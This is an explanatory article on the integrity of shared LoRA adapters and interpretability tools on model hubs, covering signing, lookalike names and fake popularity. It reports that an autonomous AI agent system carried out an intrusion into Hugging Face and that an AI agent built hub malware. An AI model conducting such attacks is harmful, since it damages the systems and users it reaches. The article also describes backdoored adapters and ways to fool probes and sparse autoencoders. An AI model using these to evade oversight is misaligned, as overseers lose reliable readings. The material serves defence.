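# Supply-chain integrity for shared model adapters and interpretability tools

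## What is shared on model hubs, and what integrity means

An adapter is a small set of trained numbers, or weights, that changes how a large language model behaves without replacing the model. Someone who wants a model to draft contracts or answer in Welsh can load a stranger's adapter onto a base model published by a company such as Meta, instead of training their own model. Researchers use interpretability tools to find out what a model represents internally, and many of these tools are weight files too. People share both kinds of file on model hubs, which are public sites where anyone can upload or download files. Supply-chain integrity concerns whether the file a user runs is what the user takes it to be, after it has passed through a publisher, a hub and perhaps several people who copied or combined it.

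Programmers have had this problem with shared code for much longer and have standard defences against it. Those defences may not carry over to adapters, because most of them establish where a file came from, while people mainly want to know what an adapter will do.

The best-known hub is Hugging Face. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (2026), wrote that it has more than 3 million models, 500,000 datasets, 1 million applications and over 18 million users. He gave no separate count for adapters. His post announced that Nvidia had agreed to buy the company for about $12.9 billion. The purchase has not closed, and on 4 December *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that closing was still some months away. The US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key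 distribution point for AI, according to Reuters reporting relayed by Stan (2026) in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. Ownership matters here because whoever runs the hub could, in principle, give any user a different file from the one the publisher uploaded.

### How a LoRA adapter works

A language model consists mostly of large tables of numbers, called weight matrices. At each layer the model takes a list of numbers x (a vector) and multiplies it by a matrix W. Ordinary fine-tuning, which means further training on new examples, adjusts every number in W. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the commonest alternative. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed leaving W alone and training a correction to it:

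W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The product BA has the same shape as W, so it can be added to W. The number r, called the rank, is small. The constant α scales the correction. Training begins with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the adapter initially changes nothing.

In a rank-1 correction, A is a single row and B a single column. Multiplying A by the input gives one number, which measures how far the input points in the direction given by A, and the layer adds B multiplied by that number to its output. The correction therefore acts as a rule: "to the extent that the input looks like this, push the output that way". A rank-16 adapter has sixteen such rules for each matrix it corrects, and since it usually corrects matrices in many layers, rules in later layers can build on the results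 of earlier ones.

Adapters are much smaller than the weights they modify. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, A and B hold 16 × 4,096 = 65,536 numbers each, or 131,072 together, which is 0.78% of the original. Sebastian Raschka uses the same matrix at rank 8 and gets half that, because the count is proportional to the rank. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues used rank 4 on only two kinds of matrix and cut the file for each customised version from 350 GB to 35 MB, which is small enough to share easily. A hundred customised versions then take 354 GB of storage, including the base model, while a hundred full copies would take 35 TB.

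A small file can substantially change what a model does. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, Hu and colleagues compared LoRA with full retraining of RoBERTa large, an older language model. LoRA trained 0.8 million numbers and averaged 89.0, while full retraining adjusted 355 million and averaged 88.9. If training so few numbers can match the benefits of full retraining, there is no reason to expect that it couldn't also introduce harmful behavior.

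Users can also merge an adapter by computing W′ once and saving the result as an ordinary model. The merged model runs a little faster, and anyone who kept the adapter can subtract it again. But someone who downloads only the merged model, which is full-sized, has no separate adapter file to inspect or remove.

### What an adapter repository contains

On a hub, each adapter has a repository, which is a folder with a history of changes. Most people who train LoRA adapters for language models use PEFT, Hugging Face's library for parameter-efficient fine-tuning. According to Hugging Face's *PEFT checkpoint format*, the library writes three files when it saves an adapter: the weights, a configuration and a model card. Publishers often add other files.

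| File | What it holds | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| `adapter_model.safetensors` (or `.bin`) | The matrices A and B for every corrected layer | Supplies the correction |
| `adapter_config.json` | Adapter type, rank, α, target layers, name of the base model | Sets where and how strongly the correction applies |
| Tokenizer files | A vocabulary and rules for cutting text into tokens | Turn the user's text into the numbers a model takes in |
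| Chat template | A short template program, in its own file or inside the tokenizer's configuration | Wraps each message in the markers and standing instructions the model expects |
| Python files (optional) | Custom code for unusual models | Run on the user's machine if the user permits it |
| `README.md` | The model card, the publisher's own description | Informs human readers; loading does not need it |

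The weight file is often tiny. Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation* gives the example of a LoRA adapter whose weights take up 6.3 MB, for a model with 350 million weights. The `.bin` and safetensors formats store the same numbers, but the older `.bin` relies on pickle, a Python storage method that can run code while it unpacks a file, whereas safetensors stores only data. Hugging Face's *LoRA* documentation describes a setting, `modules_to_save`, that lets the publisher train and ship whole layers alongside the low-rank matrices A and B, so not every adapter is a small correction.

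The configuration deserves suspicion despite its small size. Suppose an adapter has rank 16 and α of 16. The formula multiplies BA by α/r, which is 1. PEFT also supports rank-stabilised LoRA, a variant that divides α by the square root of r, which makes the multiplier 4. A publisher, or someone tampering with the repository, can therefore make the correction four times as strong by changing a single `false` to `true`, without altering the weight file. A user can also weaken the correction by accident. In its guide to converting adapters from other formats, Hugging Face tells readers to leave out the `use_rslora` setting if they don't know what it does. If a rank-16 adapter was trained with that setting on, following this advice would cut the correction to a quarter of its intended strength without raising an error.

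The configuration also links the adapter to its base model, but only loosely. It has one field for the base model's name and another for its revision, the exact saved state of that model. Both sample configurations in Hugging Face's guide leave the revision empty. The guide says a working file needs only the adapter type and the target layers, though it recommends including the base model's name. The software needs a model whose layers have matching names and shapes, so a different model from the same family will often work.

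The last part is the model card, which people read before choosing the adapter but the loading software does not use. No technical mechanism ensures that the publisher's description matches what the adapter's weights do.

### Shared interpretability tools

Most interpretability tools work on activations. An activation is the vector of numbers a model computes at a given layer for a given token. It holds the model's intermediate results at that point, but people can't read them directly. An explainer is a tool that turns activations, or other traces of the model's computation, into something people can read.

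A probe is the simplest sort. It is usually one vector of weights, trained to detect one property from an activation, such as whether the model is processing a false statement. If a model's activations have 4,096 entries, a probe may consist of 4,097 numbers, one weight for each entry and one offset.

A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation as a short list of active features, chosen from many thousands of possible ones. Each feature comes with a label such as "legal language" or "insults". The labels are ordinary text, often written by another language model, and publishers commonly store them separately from the network's weights. A sparse autoencoder is small compared with the model, but not compared with an adapter. One with 16,384 features for activations of 4,096 entries has about 134 million parameters for a single layer.

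An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations in plain English. It is usually a LoRA adapter on a base model, so everything above about adapter files applies to it too.

Python libraries such as TransformerLens and SAELens run these tools by loading the model, capturing its activations at the right layer and passing them to the explainer. People install the libraries from a package registry and fetch the weights from a model hub, so a single reading of a model can depend on both supply chains.

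### How package registries work

A package registry is a public store of software, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. A developer uploads an archive under a name and a version number. A user asks for the name, and an installer program picks a version, downloads the archive, looks up which other packages it needs, and downloads those too. One request can bring in hundreds of packages by people the user has never heard of. The registry itself vouches for very little beyond the fact that each upload came from an account with rights to the name. For the rest, users depend on a handful of devices:

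- A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file's bytes; if one bit of the file changes, so does the hash.
- A signature is a code that only the holder of a private key can produce for a given file, and that anyone with the matching public key can check.
- A provenance record is a signed statement of who made a file, from what and how.
- Pinning fixes a dependency to one exact version, by its hash or by its commit (one saved state of a repository).
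- A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a system, which lets its operators find out quickly whether they are running something that has turned out to be bad.

A model hub is much like a package registry. It has names, accounts and versions, and its files have dependencies, since an adapter needs its base model and an explainer needs the model it explains. But while software teams routinely record exact version numbers, people who load an adapter usually give only the repository's name and get whatever its latest commit contains that day.

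### Byte integrity and behavioural integrity

Integrity can mean two separate properties. A file has byte integrity if it is exactly the file its publisher released, and behavioural integrity if it does what its description says and does nothing else that is harmful. The five devices listed above deal with bytes, origins and inventories, but none of them tests behaviour.

Either property can hold without the other. Doubling every number in B and halving every number in A changes every nonzero number in the file, so the hash no longer matches, but the product BA and the adapter's behavior stay the same. Converting a file from pickle to safetensors also changes the hash without changing the behavior. These failures of byte integrity are harmless. The dangerous case is the reverse, in which someone trains a harmful adapter, signs it and publishes it with an attractive description, and every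 user receives an exact copy.

Software has this gap too, since a signed program can be malicious. But a reviewer who distrusts a Python package can read its code, and any line that sends passwords to a server is in the text, however well disguised. A reviewer who opens an adapter finds 131,072 decimal numbers for each matrix, and nothing in them corresponds to a line of code. This is a large part of why people want explainers.

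That leaves testing, but "nothing harmful besides" is a claim about every possible input. It is hard to test mainly because of backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when a certain condition, the trigger, is present. If the trigger is three particular tokens in a row and the model has a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10^15 candidates. Trying a million a second would take about 32 years and would cover only that one type of trigger. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that researchers have also built triggers from long text templates, topics and cues in another language, so a trigger is better thought of as a pattern than as a string. Testers therefore can't rely on trying every possible trigger and have to exploit some side effect of the backdoor.

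Behavioural integrity can also fail without an attacker. In experiments, Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless examples can weaken a model's safety training. An honest publisher may therefore release an adapter for summarising invoices that also makes the model more likely to help with dangerous requests. The publisher may not know about this effect, in which case the model card would omit it.

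An adapter's behaviour also depends on the base model, configuration, tokenizer and chat template used with it. A hash can show whether each file's bytes match the expected ones, but anyone making a claim about behaviour has to say which combination they tested. If any part of that combination changes, the claim may no longer hold.

### Who might tamper with a file

The least demanding attack is to publish something malicious from one's own account, which requires no break-in. Li and colleagues count this as a distinct kind of access, in which the attacker releases a backdoored adapter on a sharing platform and waits for others to download and merge it. Adapters may suit this attacker better than whole models do. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) argue in *LoRATK* that a complete model from an unknown source rarely attracts users, who prefer publishers with a track record, but that people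 will try an unknown person's adapter because it takes almost no effort. This seems plausible, although it is a premise of their work more than a finding.

Some publishers on model hubs are malicious. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes an investigation by the security company JFrog into an account that appeared on Hugging Face on 24 November 2026. The account offered what looked like a customised Llama model, but the repository contained a credential-stealing program that ran when a user loaded the model with permission for custom Python code. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. The malware was in code, which scanners and people can examine, so the case is not evidence that anyone is planting backdoors in adapter weights.

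Hijacking an account takes more skill or luck. The attacker steals an honest publisher's password or access token (a string that lets a script upload files without a password) and replaces a good file with a bad one. The bad file then appears under the publisher's name, with the publisher's download count and reputation. Its hash will match the one the hub lists, because the hub calculated that hash from the bad file. Users who pinned an earlier commit are safe, but those who take the latest version are exposed unless the publisher signs releases with a key that the hijacker failed to get.

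An attacker who compromises the hub itself has the most control. They could alter any file, for all users or only one, and change the hash displayed beside it to match. Users could detect the change only by using something they hold independently of the hub, such as an old hash in their own records or the publisher's public key.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion in July of that year. A malicious dataset exploited two weaknesses in the software that processes uploads and ran code on one of the company's machines. The intruder then gathered credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend, reaching some internal datasets and several service credentials. An autonomous AI agent system conducted the entire campaign, and OpenAI later disclosed that its own models were involved (Fortune, 2026). Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering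 with public models, and it checked its own published packages and found them clean. The intrusion ought to worry users more than these findings reassure them, because an ordinary upload was enough to get deep inside the largest distribution point for adapters.

### Three ways an explainer can mislead

A false reading from an interpretability tool can originate in the tool, the model or the text. For example, a probe reads an activation a = M(x), which the model M computes from a text x. The probe raises an alarm if the score w·a + b is above zero, where w is the probe's weights and b is an offset. An attacker can try to prevent the alarm by changing the probe's w or b, the model M, or the text x.

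An attacker can keep the alarm from ever sounding by subtracting a large number from b, which changes only one of the tool's 4,097 numbers. With a sparse autoencoder, the attacker can leave the network untouched and edit the labels, so that a feature that responds to deception is labeled "polite phrasing". Comparing the files against hashes of the publisher's originals would reveal either change, provided the user has hashes for both the labels and the weights. This comparison would not reveal that the publisher had built the tool to mislead from the start.

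An attacker may instead alter the model under study. An adapter adds vectors to a layer's output, so someone who knows w can choose a B that points against it, which lowers the score on whichever inputs A responds to. The lower score follows from the formula, but whether the model would still behave as the attacker wants has to be tested, because later layers also receive the shifted activation. A milder form of this problem can arise without an attacker. Every adapter shifts activations somewhat, so a tool trained on the plain base model may give poor readings once any adapter is in place. To check for this, users need a record of exactly which model the tool is for.

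In the remaining case, both the tool and the model are authentic, but the attacker words the text so that the probe's score stays below zero while the model does what the probe is supposed to detect. Checking files can't help because every hash matches and every signature is valid. The user has to know how the tool behaves when someone is trying to fool it.

A person who examines a suspect adapter with an explainer from the same hub therefore relies on two downloads instead of one. If both came from the same publisher, a clean result from the explainer is very weak evidence that the adapter is safe.

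## Misleading names, model cards and download counts

People choose an adapter from a web page, before downloading anything they could examine. Someone who wants a Llama model to draft better contracts searches the hub, opens one or two repositories and reads pages written mostly by their publishers.

| What the user sees | Who supplies it | What Hugging Face checks |
|---|---|---|
| Account name | Whoever registered it | That nobody else currently holds it |
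| Adapter name | The publisher | That the account has no other model with that name |
| Verified badge | Hugging Face | That the organisation controls a particular web domain |
| Model card | The publisher | Not whether it is true |
| Base model | The publisher | Not whether the adapter was really trained on it |
| Licence | The publisher | Not whether the publisher had the right to grant it |
| Benchmark scores | Usually the publisher | Usually nothing |
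| Downloads and likes | Hugging Face's counters | Not reliably whether real people are behind them |

Only the verification badge ties an account to anyone outside the hub. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found that just 3.19% of organisations had one and warned that this left room for impostors. In *Unveiling AI Supply Chain Attacks on Hugging Face*, the security company Protect AI points out that visitors easily overlook a missing badge, and that a script downloading a model by name gets no sign of whether the organisation is verified.

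### Lookalike names

A Hugging Face name has two parts, the account and the repository, as in `Qwen/Qwen2-7B`. Account names are unique, but anyone can name a repository "Qwen2-7B" under their own account. An impostor can therefore choose an account name that resembles the real one, or copy the repository name exactly under an unrelated account name.

The best-known imitation of an account was a 2023 demonstration by the French company Mithril Security. The company edited GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, to answer that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon. It called the result PoisonGPT and uploaded it under the account name `EleuterAI`, without the "h". The edited model's accuracy on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language, differed from the original's by 0.1%, so a user comparing scores would have had no reason to suspect the edit.

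Mithril uploaded a full model, but it could have spread the same falsehood with a small adapter. The editing method it used, ROME, adds the product of one column and one row to a single weight matrix, as a rank-1 LoRA adapter does. In GPT-J the edit takes 4,096 + 16,384 = 20,480 numbers, or about 41 KB at two bytes each.

Other people have registered well-known names outright. Protect AI scanned more than 500,000 models and found unaffiliated repositories under the names of companies including Facebook, Visa, SpaceX, Hyatt and 23andMe. In *Practicalities of Malicious Models*, 5stars217 (2024), a security researcher who had used malicious models in authorised attacks, ranked Hugging Face's handling of organisations as the main thing that made such attacks practical. A malicious file among so many models does little harm unless someone runs it, and people are more likely to run one published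 under a name they recognise.

In the Qwen2 campaign, a real attack that began in September 2026, the attacker copied the second part of the name. Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories across seven Hugging Face accounts, according to Antipov's *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму* (2026), a Russian news report on the company's research. The attacker passed the repositories off as small test versions of Qwen2, a family of language models from Alibaba, to catch people who run models on their own GPU servers.

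The most popular of them, `MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny`, contained no model. If a user permitted custom Python code, a script installed a cryptocurrency miner, disguised it as a Linux system process and restarted it whenever someone stopped it. Some versions also gave the attacker remote access. Pluto found the first wave because the attacker had accidentally left backup files in a test account. Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese hub, removed the linked accounts after complaints, but 19 more repositories appeared a few days later. By 28 October, `qwen2-tiny` had 28,412 of the campaign's more than 32,000 downloads. Hugging Face had blocked the repository by the time Antipov wrote, but a copy under the account `htt0118` was still available.

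Neither `MENXIANGYU` nor `htt0118` looks anything like "Qwen", so a filter for misspelt account names would have let both through.

### Names that change hands

A user can also type the right name and get the wrong file. In 2025, Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 security research team showed that when someone deleted a Hugging Face account, its name became available again. A stranger could register that name and create a repository with the old title. Any program that still loaded the model by name would then fetch the stranger's version.

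If an owner deletes an account without moving its models, programs that use them fail with an error until a stranger registers the account's name, and somebody may investigate. Transfers are harder to notice. Suppose a company buys a smaller one, moves its models to a new account and deletes the old account. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old names to the new ones, so programs keep working and nobody updates their code. Once a stranger registers the old name, the redirect stops and programs get the stranger's file instead of the real one.

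Unit 42 tried this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, cloud services whose catalogues include models from Hugging Face. Both offered several models whose original accounts no longer existed. On each service, the researchers took over one such name, uploaded a model containing code that connected back to them, and gained access to the environment where the service ran it. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models under names anyone could claim. Google now scans its catalogue daily for models whose owners have disappeared and stops customers from deploying them. If the scan checks only for missing accounts, someone who claims a deleted account's name before the next scan could still get past it.

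The consequences for adapters could be worse than for full models. PEFT can automatically download whatever base model an adapter's configuration names. If the configuration gives no revision, someone who takes over an abandoned base model's name could change how every such adapter behaves. The adapter files would be unchanged, so their hashes would still match and their signatures would still be valid. Unit 42 tested full models and not this variant, but the attack requires nothing beyond what Unit 42 demonstrated. Naming an exact commit of the base model prevents the attack, because the attacker's files cannot produce the same commit and loading fails.

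### Copied, incomplete and false model cards

Anyone can copy a model card in seconds. In May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found malware in `Open-OSS/privacy-filter`, a repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the attacker copied OpenAI's card almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's own PDF. The copy differed from the original in one place, where it told users to run `start.bat` or `loader.py`. A careful user who followed the link to check the description would have found a genuine OpenAI document and been reassured.

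Even among honest publishers, many model cards are missing or vague. Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Learning Model and Dataset Documentation, Supply Chain*, gathered 760,460 models and 175,000 datasets from Hugging Face and tried to reconstruct which had been made from which. Inconsistent documentation made this harder, as did references that could mean more than one model or dataset. They cite earlier research which found that most models and datasets on the hub lack documentation, and that the less popular ones are more likely to have gaps. Publishers mostly fill in cards by hand from a template. Automation doesn't always help, because the software may record a folder path instead of the base model's name if someone trains an adapter on a base model saved on their own disk.

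Counting the missing fields in model cards does little to detect false entries, however. A survey of completeness would give the top score to a card whose publisher had filled in every field falsely.

The base-model field is easy to falsify because the name appears in two places. Hugging Face reads it from the card to list the adapter under its base model, while the loading software reads it from the configuration. A publisher could put a popular model in the card to attract visitors and a different one in the configuration. They might also misstate the base model to hide restrictive licence terms. Some model licences, as Stalnaker and colleagues explain, limit commercial use above a certain number of users or forbid using a model's output to train competitors. A company that relies on a false card may unknowingly break such a licence.

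Benchmark scores also usually come from the publisher, with no independent check. A publisher can invent them, train the adapter on the test questions, or report only the best of twenty attempts. Many outsiders test large models independently, which gives some protection against misleading scores, but an adapter for a narrow task, such as summarising Portuguese tenancy agreements, probably has no independent testers.

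### What download counts measure

Hugging Face counts a download when a program requests a designated file, typically a small configuration file, so the count doesn't measure users or even complete downloads. Automated tests may fetch the same small model hundreds of times a day, and they can account for most of a legitimate repository's downloads. This may be partly why the Qwen2 attacker imitated test models, for which neither a high download count nor an obscure publisher is unusual.

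Attackers can also fake popularity. `Open-OSS/privacy-filter` reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer concluded that the numbers were almost certainly inflated. The account names behind the likes were evidence of this, because all but 10 of the 667 followed one of two patterns: 504 had a first name, a surname and three digits, and 153 had an adjective, a noun and four digits. Stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, which work much like likes, can be faked too. *Новый вредоносный репозиторий каждые 30 секунд* (Antipov, December 2026) reports on malicious repositories aimed at gamers on GitHub and Hugging Face, in a deception that involved hundreds of thousands of stars.

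Inflated counts also make it hard to tell how much damage an attack did. Pluto's researchers warned that downloads of the fake Qwen2 models did not equal infected servers. They estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000, or roughly 16 cents for each of the 32,000 downloads. Most of them probably earned the attacker nothing. The researchers also saw nine machines, apparently from one cluster, begin mining together and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator noticed.

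Even an accurate download count would be weak evidence that an adapter is safe. Users notice when an adapter writes poor summaries, and they may complain or leave. But a backdoored adapter can write good summaries until someone supplies the trigger, so it can attract thousands of satisfied users, as a competent attacker would want.

### Why adapters may be more exposed than full models

*LoRATK* (Liu et al.) assumes that people are more willing to try a stranger's adapter. There are several other reasons to expect that adapters make it easier to mislead people.

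Users may trust an adapter because of its base model's reputation. The adapter's page links to a model by a company such as Meta or Alibaba, and most of the weights the user runs do come from that company, so it is easy to forget that the remaining 1% can change the model's output. Adapters also tend to serve narrow purposes, so an attacker may need few downloads to lead a category. If the leading adapter has 300 downloads, 301 are enough to overtake it. And since adapters are cheap to train, one person can publish dozens under different accounts and see which ones become popular.

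It is reasonable to infer that adapters are more exposed than full models, but nobody has properly measured this, and the record so far doesn't confirm it. The Qwen2 and Privacy Filter attackers both posed as publishers of full models, and both relied on malicious code rather than weights. The Qwen2 case even counts somewhat against the *LoRATK* premise, because at least some people ran what they took to be a full model from an account they had never heard of. But most of the downloads may have been automatic, and people don't choose a tiny test model with much care.

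### What carries over from package registries

Package registries' simplest defence against impostors is to refuse names that are too similar to existing ones. npm rejects a new package whose name differs from an existing one only in punctuation. PyPI ignores capitals and treats hyphens, underscores and dots as the same character. A model hub could apply similar rules to account names, and a check for single missing letters would have stopped `EleuterAI`.

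A similarity check would not work for repository names. An honest publisher of an adapter for Llama 3 will normally put "Llama 3" in its name so that people can find it. Meta's licence also requires the names of models made from Llama 3 to begin with "Llama 3", so the check would flag everyone who complied. HiddenLayer found malicious repositories called `anthfu/DeepSeek-V4-Pro` and `anthfu/Qwen3.6-35B-A3B-Claude-4.6-Opus-Reasoning-Distilled-GGUF`, and the second name follows the conventions hobbyists use for genuine derivatives.

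Reserved namespaces give one organisation the sole right to publish under a prefix. On npm, only people authorised by a company can publish packages that begin with that company's `@` name. Hugging Face already has this arrangement, because every repository belongs to an account, but a stranger can register a famous name first. Maven Central, the main registry for Java, prevents this by basing prefixes on web domains, so anyone who wants to publish under `com.example` has to prove that they control example.com. Hugging Face could require the same proof for accounts named after well-known companies such as Visa and SpaceX, though it would have to decide which less obvious names qualify.

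Model hubs could adopt the practice of retiring deleted accounts' names without changing it, since it doesn't depend on what the files contain. GitHub already retires the names of popular repositories in some circumstances. Model hubs are not the only ones to make the mistake of allowing reuse. PyPI still let people re-register the names of deleted projects in 2024, when JFrog reported that attackers were exploiting this. The mistake seems easy to fix, and losing some attractive names would be a minor drawback.

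Verified-publisher schemes work less well for adapters than for full models. They suit organisations with a web domain and a reputation to lose, and many adapters come from individuals who have neither. A hub could let individuals link their accounts to a personal website, which would help users recognise the same person next time but would not show that the person was honest. For organisations, it would be more useful to pass the badge on to the loading software, so that a program could refuse uploads from unverified accounts unless its user overrode this. Signatures could serve the same purpose without relying on the hub.

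### What a machine could check on a card

A program can check some of a card's statements about the files with little computation. It can list the file formats, detect pickle files or Python code, and compare the file sizes with what the named model would need. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, March 2026) described a repository that was presented as a Qwen2 model but held only a 10.2 KB malicious pickle file. The smallest released Qwen2 model has about half a billion weights, which take up roughly 1 GB. Yet every scanner on the hub had either reported no issue or was still waiting to run, and the repository had 108 downloads in three days.

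A program can predict an adapter's file size from its configuration. At rank 16, correcting two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices in each of 32 layers takes 64 × 131,072 = 8,388,608 numbers, or 16.8 MB at two bytes each, so a small file is not suspicious in itself. If the file is twice the predicted size, the publisher has included something else, perhaps for a good reason.

A program can partly check the declared base model by comparing the card with the configuration and testing whether the adapter's matrices fit the model named. A mismatch proves the declaration wrong, but a match is only weak evidence that it is right, because different models can share the same structure. Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B come from different companies, yet both have 32 layers whose weight matrices have identical shapes and names, so an adapter trained for one will usually load on the other without an error. To find out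 which model the adapter was trained for, a checker would have to run it on both and see which combination better predicts text like the adapter's training data. Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem within a single model. Activations generally have the same length at every layer, so an autoencoder built for layer 12 will load at layer 20 and produce results that look plausible but are meaningless. A checker can catch this by measuring how accurately the autoencoder reconstructs the layer's activations.

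Claims about behaviour are harder to verify. A hub could confirm a score by rerunning a public benchmark, if someone paid for the computing time, but that would cover only the questions in the benchmark. If an adapter gives a planted answer to one question in 100,000, a test of 10,000 randomly chosen questions would miss it about 90% of the time (0.99999^10,000 ≈ 0.905). Anyone who already suspected PoisonGPT could have exposed it by asking who first walked on the Moon, but nothing would have directed an automatic checker to that question rather than millions of others.

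## Hashes, signatures and provenance records

When someone downloads an adapter, the hub has to deliver the file that the publisher released. The hash on the adapter's page can't guarantee this, since an intruder who replaced the file could change the hash too. Software publishers address this problem by signing their releases, and model publishers now can as well. In *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) announced a free signing tool from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. They pointed out that hubs such as Kaggle and Hugging Face gave no indication of whether an uploaded model was the one its makers had meant to train. OpenSSF has since made the tool's signature format a standard, called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS).

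### Signing an adapter folder

Suppose Ana has trained an adapter that summarises Portuguese tenancy agreements. Her folder, `tenancy-lora`, holds the weights, the configuration, a tokenizer file, a chat template and a model card. She runs `model_signing sign tenancy-lora`. The process relies on Sigstore, a free public service for signing software, and goes roughly like this:

1. The tool hashes each file. With SHA-256, a common choice, every hash is 32 bytes long, whether the file is a 1 KB configuration or 16.8 MB of weights.
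2. It lists the file names and their hashes in a manifest.
3. It puts the manifest into an in-toto statement, a standard format for claims about software.
4. Ana logs in with an existing account, such as a Google or GitHub account. Sigstore checks the login and issues a certificate, which states that a newly made key belongs to ana@example.org. The certificate expires soon afterwards.
5. The tool signs the statement with that key and wraps the statement and signature in a simple container, the Dead Simple Signing Envelope (DSSE).
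6. Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a public log, which anyone can read and nobody can quietly edit.
7. The tool saves the envelope, the certificate and proof of the log entry as one small file. Ana uploads it next to the adapter.

Bruno, who wants to use the adapter, downloads the folder and the signature file. He runs the `verify` command with the signer he expects (ana@example.org) and the identity provider she logs in with. The tool checks that Sigstore issued the certificate to that address, that the log entry was made while the short-lived certificate was valid, and that the signature matches the statement. It then hashes Bruno's copies of the files and compares them with the manifest. Verification fails if any of these checks fails.

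A single signature covers the whole folder, which *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, by Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, presents as a main feature of the format. With separate signatures, an attacker could combine a genuine new weight file with a genuine old configuration, and every signature would be valid. Signing only the weights is worse. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates that passes signature checks when publishers leave those files unsigned. Signing every file, and checking every file when the model runs, stops this attack. It also stops the one-word change to an adapter's configuration that makes its correction four times as strong.

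The short-lived key removes the problem of people losing control of their signing keys. If Ana kept one key for years, a thief who copied it could sign anything as Ana. With Sigstore, a thief would have to take over her login, and each false signature would appear in the public log, which only helps if somebody reads it. A company can pay someone to watch for signatures it didn't make, but a hobbyist who publishes an adapter probably won't. OMS also accepts ordinary long-lived keys and company certificates, though Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends the method above as the default.

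### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature on Ana's folder proves that someone who controlled her login vouched for exactly these files. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), calls this an integrity claim. The signature doesn't prove that the summaries are accurate or that the adapter is harmless. It also covers the model card, but only as evidence that Ana published it, so she can't blame the hub if the card is false.

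An old release keeps its valid signature, so a compromised hub could give Bruno last year's version, with a fault that Ana has since fixed. The hub could also delete the signature file. CoSAI suggests that nobody can pass off a model as a company's own if the company signs all its models. This is true only if users know that the company signs everything and refuse unsigned models.

Bruno also has to learn Ana's address from somewhere other than the adapter's page. If he copies it from that page, an attacker who controls the page can replace the files, the signature and the address together. Lookalike names are a problem for signatures as well as accounts. Whoever registers `EleuterAI` can also register a matching email address and use it to produce valid signatures.

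Sigstore does not record where a file has been since its publisher signed it. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) notes that a file has the same signature on every registry that hosts it. This mostly helps Bruno, who can safely download the adapter from a mirror. But a company that requires staff to use only its own vetted hub would need another way to enforce that rule.

The publisher of a sparse autoencoder has to sign the feature labels along with the weights, or an attacker can edit the labels without invalidating the signature.

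### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA has gone furthest in signing models. CoSAI reports that every model NVIDIA has published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025 has carried an OMS signature. But signing is much easier for a company with a security team that publishes its own models than for a hub where millions of strangers upload files.

Google's security team prototyped automatic model signing on Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes how users upload models as usual and Kaggle signs each one with the uploader's Kaggle identity. OpenSSF calls this work both an integration and an experiment, so it isn't clear whether Kaggle now signs ordinary uploads.

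OpenSSF names NGC and Kaggle as hubs that have integrated the standard, but not Hugging Face, which Sigstore's announcement mentions only as a hub that could adopt it. Publishers on Hugging Face can still sign a folder themselves and upload the signature, but few seem to do so. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (August 2026) reports that publishers on open hubs rarely sign whole bundles. An adapter on Hugging Face today will therefore probably have no signature.

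Verification of model signatures lags behind signing. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that even NVIDIA's signed models still had to be verified manually on download. Red Hat ships an add-on for Kubernetes (software that runs services across many machines) that verifies a model before the service using it starts, but only if an administrator has labelled that service for checking. Signatures don't protect anyone unless a program checks them, so building verification into the libraries that load adapters would probably do more good than persuading many more publishers to sign.

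### How signing fares against each attacker

The outcome depends partly on whose identity signs the file.

| Attacker | Publisher signs with a separate login | Hub signs at upload |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious publisher | Valid signature on the bad file | Valid signature on the bad file |
| Hijacker of a hub account | Signature missing or wrong | Valid signature on the bad file |
| Intruder in the hub itself | Signature missing or wrong | Depends on whether the intruder can issue identities |

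Signing doesn't stop malicious publishers, who can sign a backdoored adapter as easily as Ana signs hers. CoSAI hopes that publishers caught in a false claim will lose their users' trust. That might deter an established publisher like NVIDIA, but it won't deter someone who opened seven accounts to distribute fake Qwen2 models and can open more. Signing may even help such people a little if users take "signed" to mean "safe".

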